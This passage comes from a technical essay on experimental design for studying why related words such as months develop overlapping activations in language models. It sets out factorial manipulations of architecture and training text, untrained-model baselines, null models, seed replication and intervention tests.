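Measuring excess overlap in the Parc models would test this directly. One could put related words and matched unrelated words into the same varied sentences, then calculate the excess overlap for each pair in every model. The six seeds show how much the results vary when the architecture stays the same. If the average excess were 0.20 in the transformers and 0.12 in the Mamba models, while seeds of one design differed by only 0.01, that would mean the architecture affects the amount of overlap. If the same pairs ranked highest in every design, the text would be the likely reason those pairs overlap and others do not. One would also have to compare the designs'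 common overlap, since it affects the size of the raw excess.

The checkpoints could also show whether related words develop overlapping activations at the same point in training in all three designs. But each model trained for only 4,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens, so the checkpoints cover only the early part of what a large model learns, when simple word statistics may matter more than they do later. All three designs also have token embeddings and layers that add their outputs to a running sum. If all three had the same excess overlap, attention would not be necessary for it, but these shared parts still could be.

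## Which experiments would separate architecture from learning?

The Parc models vary the architecture and keep the text the same, while the experiments with duplicated vocabularies do the reverse. Neither can show whether the effect of the text depends on the architecture. Testing that requires a factorial experiment, with models trained on every combination of the architectures and texts being compared.

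### Related and unrelated pairs

The experiment should measure excess overlap, which is how much more the activations overlap for related pairs than for comparable unrelated ones. A simple way to make the unrelated pairs is to swap words between related pairs, so that January–February and gravel–sand become January–sand and gravel–February. Every word then appears equally often in both sets, so a word that is rare or splits into several tokens contributes to both averages. The swaps should be between pairs of similar frequency, because two rare words can develop similar activations when a rare word and a common one would not.

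Swapping does not balance spelling, since "September" shares an ending with "October" but not with "sand". The easiest solution is to leave out related pairs that share a token or a long string of letters. Each remaining word then goes into the same large set of sentences, one test word per sentence, and each comparison is between two different sentences.

### The factors

| Factor | Conditions |
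| --- | --- |
| Architecture | Transformer, Mamba, RWKV |
| Text | Intact, or one of four edited versions |
| Objective | Predict the next token, or a random one of the next ten |
| Width | 256 or 1,024 dimensions |
| Seed | Ten per combination |

The four edited texts remove or add specific statistics:

- Shuffled words: a random test word of similar frequency replaces each occurrence of a test word. "January" and "gravel" then occur in the same mix of sentences.
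- No shared passages: the researchers delete every passage that contains both words of a related pair.
- No shared neighbours: they also delete passages in which either word appears near a word that is typical of both, such as "snow" for the two winter months.
- Clones: a new token replaces half the occurrences of some test words, as in the duplicated vocabularies.

Deleting passages also makes the test words rarer, so the comparison text must lose an equal number of passages containing those words, chosen at random. Karkada and colleagues ran their month-deletion test by editing a table of counts for word vectors, so the second and third versions would extend it to transformers trained on text.

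The alternative objective keeps most information about which words occur near each other but little about their order. Filling in missing words is a more familiar objective, but it normally requires a model that reads in both directions. Mamba and RWKV read from left to right, so using it would mean changing their architecture as well as the objective.

If a single source produced the excess overlap, we would expect these results (a dash means that the source makes no prediction of its own):

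| Manipulation | Architecture acting directly | Word statistics | Training process | Shortage of dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | Same excess | None | None | None |
| Shuffled words | Same | None | None | None |
| No shared passages | Same | Slightly lower | – | – |
| No shared neighbours | Same | Much lower | – | – |
| Clones | Clones don't overlap | Clones overlap strongly | – | – |
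| Different objective | Same | Same | Higher or lower | – |
| More dimensions | Same | Same | – | Lower |
| Different architecture | Differs even before training | Same | – | Same at equal width |

Three columns agree in the first two rows because neither the optimiser nor a lack of space can favour January–February over January–gravel unless the two pairs are used differently in the text. Only the later rows can separate these sources, and a real model may well show a mixture of them.

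Shuffling should also raise the cosines of both kinds of pair, since words with the same use converge. The excess would be zero because "January" and "gravel" would converge just as much as "January" and "February". Someone who measured only "January" and "February" might therefore conclude that shuffling had made them more related.

### Subtracting the untrained model

Let R be the average cosine of the related pairs and U that of the unrelated pairs. The excess overlap that appears through training is a difference in differences:

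learned excess = (R − U in the trained model) − (R − U in the untrained model)

As an invented example, suppose the overlap between related concepts (R) is 0.62 after training and 0.33 before it, while the overlap between unrelated concepts (U) is 0.45 after training and 0.31 before it. The excess, R − U, is 0.17 after training and 0.02 before it, so the learned excess is 0.17 − 0.02 = 0.15. Subtracting U removes the overlap common to all pairs, and subtracting the untrained excess removes any extra overlap the related pairs had before training, such as from shared word fragments.

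For single-token words, the excess overlap between related concepts in untrained models is zero on average, so a single untrained model mostly adds noise to the estimate. Averaging over a hundred random initialisations reduces this noise and takes little compute, since none of them needs training.

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used difference-in-differences to estimate how much Pythia models memorise. They took the change in a model's log-probability for a batch of text after training on it, and subtracted the change for held-out text over the same steps. The method assumes that both log-probabilities would have changed by the same amount without training on the batch (parallel trends), and that training on the batch has no effect before it happens (no anticipation).

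Parallel trends is the difficult assumption for word pairs. It requires that the cosines of related and unrelated pairs would have changed equally if the related words had not appeared in similar contexts. If the related words were rarer, for example, rarity alone could make their vectors more similar. Training on the shuffled text tests the assumption directly, because the cosines of both sets of pairs should then change in parallel throughout training. If they don't, the matching is probably flawed.

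Comparing edited and unedited words inside one model raises another problem, because the edits can affect both. When Schäfer and colleagues duplicated only half of the vocabulary, average surprisal rose by 0.018 for the duplicated tokens and by 0.012 for the tokens they had left alone. The design therefore needs separate models trained on intact text as controls.

When all words have highly overlapping activations, the raw excess for related words shrinks, and the amount of this common overlap can differ greatly before and after training. The researchers should therefore repeat the calculation after subtracting the average activation over a broad set of words.

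### A two-by-two example

Suppose researchers train a transformer and a recurrent network on intact text and on text without shared neighbours. The following values for the learned excess are invented:

| | Intact text | No shared neighbours | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Recurrent network | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.16 | 0.05 | |

The main effect of the text is the difference between the column averages, 0.16 − 0.05 = 0.11. The main effect of the architecture is the difference between the row averages, 0.13 − 0.08 = 0.05. The interaction measures how much the effect of the text depends on the architecture:

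(0.20 − 0.06) − (0.12 − 0.04) = 0.14 − 0.08 = 0.06

Intact text adds 0.14 to the excess in the transformer but only 0.08 in the recurrent network.

Suppose the excess is zero in both the transformer and the recurrent network before training. After training on the same intact text, it is 0.20 in the transformer and 0.12 in the recurrent network, so the choice of architecture changes the excess by 0.08. Comparing only trained and untrained transformers would not reveal this effect, because an untrained model can show only how the architecture affects activations directly, not how it affects what the model learns.

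That effect on learning appears as an interaction between architecture and training. The difference between the architectures is zero before training and 0.08 after it. With the edited text, the difference after training is only 0.02, so the difference also depends on the statistics of the training text.

An interaction can also depend on whether the architectures are compared by differences or by ratios. In the example, the transformer's excess is 1.67 times the recurrent network's with intact text and 1.5 times with edited text, so by ratios the two respond to the edit in nearly the same way. The transformer may just have larger cosines between all related words, in which case the interaction of 0.06 would not mean that it uses shared neighbours differently. Reporting both differences and ratios would let readers see whether the interaction depends on the scale.

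### Why percentages don't carry over

Researchers often divide the variance in such a table among the factors. In the example, the text accounts for 78% of the variance, the architecture for 16% and their interaction for 6%. These are shares of the variance in overlap, so they don't show that about four fifths of the overlap itself comes from the text.

The percentages depend on how much the researchers change each factor. If they had made a milder edit, removing only the passages that contain both words of a pair, the excess might have fallen from 0.20 to 0.18 in the transformer and from 0.12 to 0.11 in the recurrent network. The text would then account for 4% of the variance and the architecture for 96%, even though the models and the intact text were the same as before.

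Even under a fixed set of conditions, the shares attributed to the text and the architecture don't have to add up to 100%. Suppose shuffling the words removes the whole excess of 0.20, and changing the architecture removes 0.08, or 40%. The text is then necessary for all of the excess, including the part that also depends on the architecture. Similarly, a plant needs both water and light to grow, so its growth can't be divided into a share for each.

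### Which untrained model?

The answer an untrained model gives depends on which random weights it has. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, replaced the weights inside the layers of trained transformers with random numbers, in 156 combinations of architecture, seed, and type and scale of randomness. They measured how far each document's average activation lay from those of other documents, relative to the spread of tokens within the document, and how many directions those tokens spread over.

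Small random weights mostly made the tokens in a document collapse towards a few directions, while large ones mostly made the documents hard to tell apart. Eight trained models from five architecture families all ended in a small region between these extremes. Their typical distance from the group's centre corresponds to a factor of about 1.2, compared with 2 to 25 for groups of random networks with the same type of initialisation. Song and colleagues did not measure related words, but an untrained baseline for common overlap could be very high or quite low depending on the scale of the weights.

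The random versions that Heap and colleagues compared would each answer a different question about excess overlap:

| Null model | What it keeps from training | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh initialisation | Nothing | Is there excess overlap before any learning? |
| Re-randomised weights, matched scale | The mean and variance of each weight matrix | Does the size of the trained weights matter? |
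| Trained embeddings, random layers | The token vectors | How much excess can random layers pass on? |
| New noise for each token | The layers | Is there a flaw in the sentences or the measurement? |

Fresh initialisation (step 0) is the natural baseline for a difference in differences because training starts there. But a trained model often has much larger weights than it began with. Heap and colleagues suggest this is why SAE measurements on the re-randomised networks were closer to those on trained networks than measurements at step 0 were. If we compare a trained model only with step 0, we can therefore mistake an effect of larger weights for an effect of learned content.

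The noise control is most useful when the noise replaces only the test word, because any remaining excess overlap must then come from the surrounding words.

Matching the mean and variance is still a loose control. A weight matrix stretches some directions more than others, and its spectrum lists by how much. A stricter null keeps the spectrum and randomises the directions. *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) applied this kind of test to a method for aligning concepts across languages, in 17 models and four language pairs. The method did no better than the matched-spectrum version (p = 0.95), so its apparent success did not depend on the particular directions it used.

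*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists further nulls, including randomly rotating the activations, resetting a single block of layers, and using partly trained checkpoints. Rotations can't test for excess overlap because they leave every cosine unchanged, but they would be a sensible null for claims about shared neurons. Resetting one block at a time could show which layers the excess depends on.

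The paper also gives a simple test. Compute the same score in B random networks, and let k be the number that score at least as high as the trained one. The p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

The lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, when a trained model is compared with 20 random networks, and 0.5 when it is compared with one. Nalagatla and colleagues used only one random version of each model, which is too few to interpret the 11 of 175 concepts that passed their threshold in the untrained Mistral.

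Showing that a probe does better than chance is a much weaker result than showing that it does better than probes on random networks. In one of the paper's experiments, linear probes for positive and negative film reviews did better than chance at every layer of a trained BERT, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomised versions of the model.

### Checkpoints and frozen parts

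The experiment should save many checkpoints, especially early ones, because a final model doesn't show how its overlap arose. In the colour-shape language of Zhao and colleagues, the semantic overlap appeared early and later faded, so a study of only the finished models would have missed most of it.

Architectures may also learn at different speeds. If a transformer has more excess overlap than a recurrent network after 1,000 steps, the recurrent network may still reach the same overlap later in training. Comparing the models again at equal loss would help distinguish a lasting difference from a difference in speed.

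Freezing parts of a network at random values during training shows which parts must be trained for related concepts to overlap. One experiment trains only the embeddings, and another trains only the layers. In the second, the embeddings of "January" and "February" stay nearly perpendicular, so if their activations deeper in the network overlap more than those of unrelated words, the trained layers must have produced the excess. If the excess is as large as in a normally trained model, overlapping embeddings are not necessary for overlapping activations.

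Heap and colleagues combined random layers with embeddings that had been trained alongside other layers. If the random layers are instead frozen while the embeddings are trained, the embeddings can adapt to them. Zhong and Andreas (2024) found that transformers can learn surprisingly capable algorithms this way. A null result with transplanted embeddings would therefore not show that random layers cannot support overlap.

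### Languages with known structure

In English, words that share many neighbours also tend to appear together, and both tend to be related in meaning. An artificial language can separate these properties. For example, researchers could invent four sets of word pairs:

| | Often in the same sentence | Never in the same sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same neighbours | Set A | Set B |
| Different neighbours | Set C | Set D |

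Excess overlap should be greatest between sets A and B if it comes from shared contexts, and between sets A and C if it comes from direct co-occurrence. The invented words can also go into otherwise ordinary text, which keeps most of the complexity of real language.

Simpler models are also useful for comparison when a language's structure is known. Semantic overlap in the colour-shape language also rose and fell in Zhao and colleagues' model that only sums word vectors, so the effect doesn't require attention or depth in that language. Attention and depth may be necessary in languages where the relevant word depends on the order or structure of the sentence, which a sum of vectors doesn't preserve.

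### Seeds and word pairs

A claim about an architecture is about what happens when it is trained, so the unit of replication is the training run. Measuring more word pairs in the same model makes the estimate for that model more precise, but it doesn't show what another run would produce.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the excess has a standard deviation of 0.10 across word pairs, and that the average excess has a standard deviation of 0.02 across seeds. A researcher trains one model of each architecture, tests 500 pairs, and finds that the averages differ by 0.02. Two runs of the same architecture would typically differ by 0.028, so this difference could easily come from the choice of seeds. Treating the pairs as independent would make it look highly significant, because the standard error for the difference would be only 0.006. With ten seeds per architecture, the standard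 error due to seeds is 0.009, and a difference of 0.02 would be some evidence that the architectures differ.

Measuring an interaction as precisely as a main effect takes four times as many runs. In a two-by-two design with n seeds per cell, the standard error due to seeds is 0.02/√n for a main effect and 0.04/√n for the interaction. Training each architecture on the same text in the same order for a given seed, as Michaelov and colleagues did with the Parc models, can reduce this noise because the analysis can then compare matched runs.

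Some training runs also fail in unusual ways. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained nine additional versions of each of five Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. Training was mostly consistent, but two of the ten runs at the largest size had sudden jumps in loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. If each architecture had been trained only once, one of these failures could have been mistaken for an effect of model size. Researchers should decide in advance how to treat such runs and report the results with and without them.

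A seed in PolyPythias changes both the starting weights and the composition of the training batches, so these runs can't separate their effects. Separating them would require training models on every combination of several sets of starting weights and several orders of the text.

Word pairs are not independent either. January–February and January–March share a word, and all pairs of months share a topic. A set of 100 words, perhaps from ten topics, gives 4,950 pairs, so counting pairs overstates the amount of independent data. The analysis should resample whole topics, or use a statistical model with separate variation for seeds, topics and words. Pairs of months alone can't show whether the excess is much smaller for other topics.

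### Measures fixed in advance

The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit compares Qwen2 and FLAN-T5. CKA and nearest-neighbour agreement gave opposite results on whether the trained or the untrained models were more alike. Procrustes analysis, which rotates one set of activations to match the other as closely as possible, gave the same order as CKA, with scores of 0.95 for the untrained models and about 0.11 for the trained ones.

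The measures also gave different results for architecture. CKA at the middle layers was 0.16 to 0.42 among three models that process text from left to right, and at most 0.11 between any of them and FLAN-T5, whose encoder processes text in both directions. The corresponding ranges for nearest-neighbour agreement, 0.19 to 0.43 and 0.10 to 0.40, largely overlap. Even a clear difference would be hard to attribute to architecture, because FLAN-T5 also has a different objective and different training data. Cárdenas Piepereit acknowledges choosing to rely on nearest neighbours only after the problem with the other measures appeared.

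Researchers could reasonably measure excess overlap with the raw cosine difference, the same difference after subtracting the average activation, and the share of words that are closer to their related partner than to their unrelated one. The last measure uses only ranks, so a few huge activations influence it less. Researchers should also fix the layers, the token positions and the correction for multiple tests before they see any results. If the measures disagree, they should report all of them, because the disagreement is a finding about the geometry.

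### Does the shared direction affect both concepts?

The measurements so far only describe where activations lie, but a direction that two concepts share may have no effect on the model's predictions. To test whether it does, one can estimate a "month" direction from the ten months other than January and February, by subtracting the average activation of matched unrelated words from the average of those months. One can then remove this direction from the activations at "January" and "February" in new sentences. If the model uses the direction for both words, its predictions of text that could follow any month, such as a date, should get worse after both.

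If the month direction has a cosine of 0.45 with the activation at "February", removing it takes away 0.45², or 20%, of the activation's squared length. Removing a random direction in 768 dimensions as a control would take away only 0.13% on average, so removing almost any meaningful direction would do more damage. A fairer control is a direction perpendicular to the month direction that also accounts for 20% of the squared length.

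A useful complementary experiment is to add the direction to the activation of an unrelated word, such as "gravel". If the direction represents months in general, this should make dates more likely without favouring words typical of January over those typical of February. The result may depend on the layer, so intervening at a single layer could miss an effect. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues moved activations from one translation prompt into another and found that the activations encode the output language at an earlier layer than the concept to translate.

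High similarity doesn't guarantee that such an intervention will work. Cárdenas Piepereit trained small networks to convert one model's activations into another's. For three pairs of models, the converted activations identified the correct question out of 20 in 45 to 50% of cases. But when Cárdenas Piepereit inserted them while the second model was writing, its text matched the right question in 23% of 30 trials for one pair and never for the other two. The experiment concerns two models rather than two concepts, but it is a good reason to measure effects separately from similarity.

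Researchers can also change the weights by training the model briefly on new facts about "January", then test whether its predictions about "February" change more than those about "gravel". *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026) reports a similar experiment with GPT-2 Large. For each of 100 target concepts, the researchers trained the model on the target together with 75 other concepts. The closely related concepts also shared more words with the target in the original design, so the researchers added a version without the shared strings.

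Even then, the model gave the target answers 11.6 percentage points less probability when the other concepts were closely rather than weakly related. The probability was lower for 79% of the targets. Related concepts can thus interfere with each other without sharing any wording. If overlapping activations cause this interference, it should be strongest for the pairs with the most excess overlap.

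### An affordable version

The full design has 3 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 10 = 600 training runs. Schäfer and colleagues trained their 12-layer model in six hours on one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. At that rate, 600 runs would take 150 days on one card, while a two-by-two design with ten seeds would take ten days. The other architectures may be slower to train.

Some of the work can use existing models and needs no new training. PolyPythias provides ten runs at each of five sizes, with 154 checkpoints per run, including the untrained model. Measuring overlap between matched word pairs in these checkpoints would show when excess overlap appears and how much it varies between seeds. The Parc models would allow a comparison of architectures trained on identical text. The new runs could then focus on varying the statistics of the text, which neither collection does.

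One training run can test several edits if each applies to different words. For example, one model might be trained on text where the months lose their shared passages and the tools get clones, and the next on text where the two edits are swapped. Since edits to some words slightly affect others, a few models should be trained on unedited text.

How far the results would apply to large models is uncertain. In PolyPythias, changes in how well probes could read linguistic information from the activations had an average correlation of 0.99 between model sizes. This is encouraging, but any two measures that rise during training will correlate, and probe accuracy doesn't measure excess overlap. The six-hour model was also trained on only 1.2 billion tokens, whereas most of van der Wal and colleagues' measures began to improve at about 2 billion and levelled off at about 20 billion. The stages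 don't correspond exactly, because the six-hour model made more updates per token, and its duplicated tokens did reach a cosine of about 0.8. The six-hour model should be adequate for frequent words, but a few longer runs would be needed to show whether differences between architectures last.
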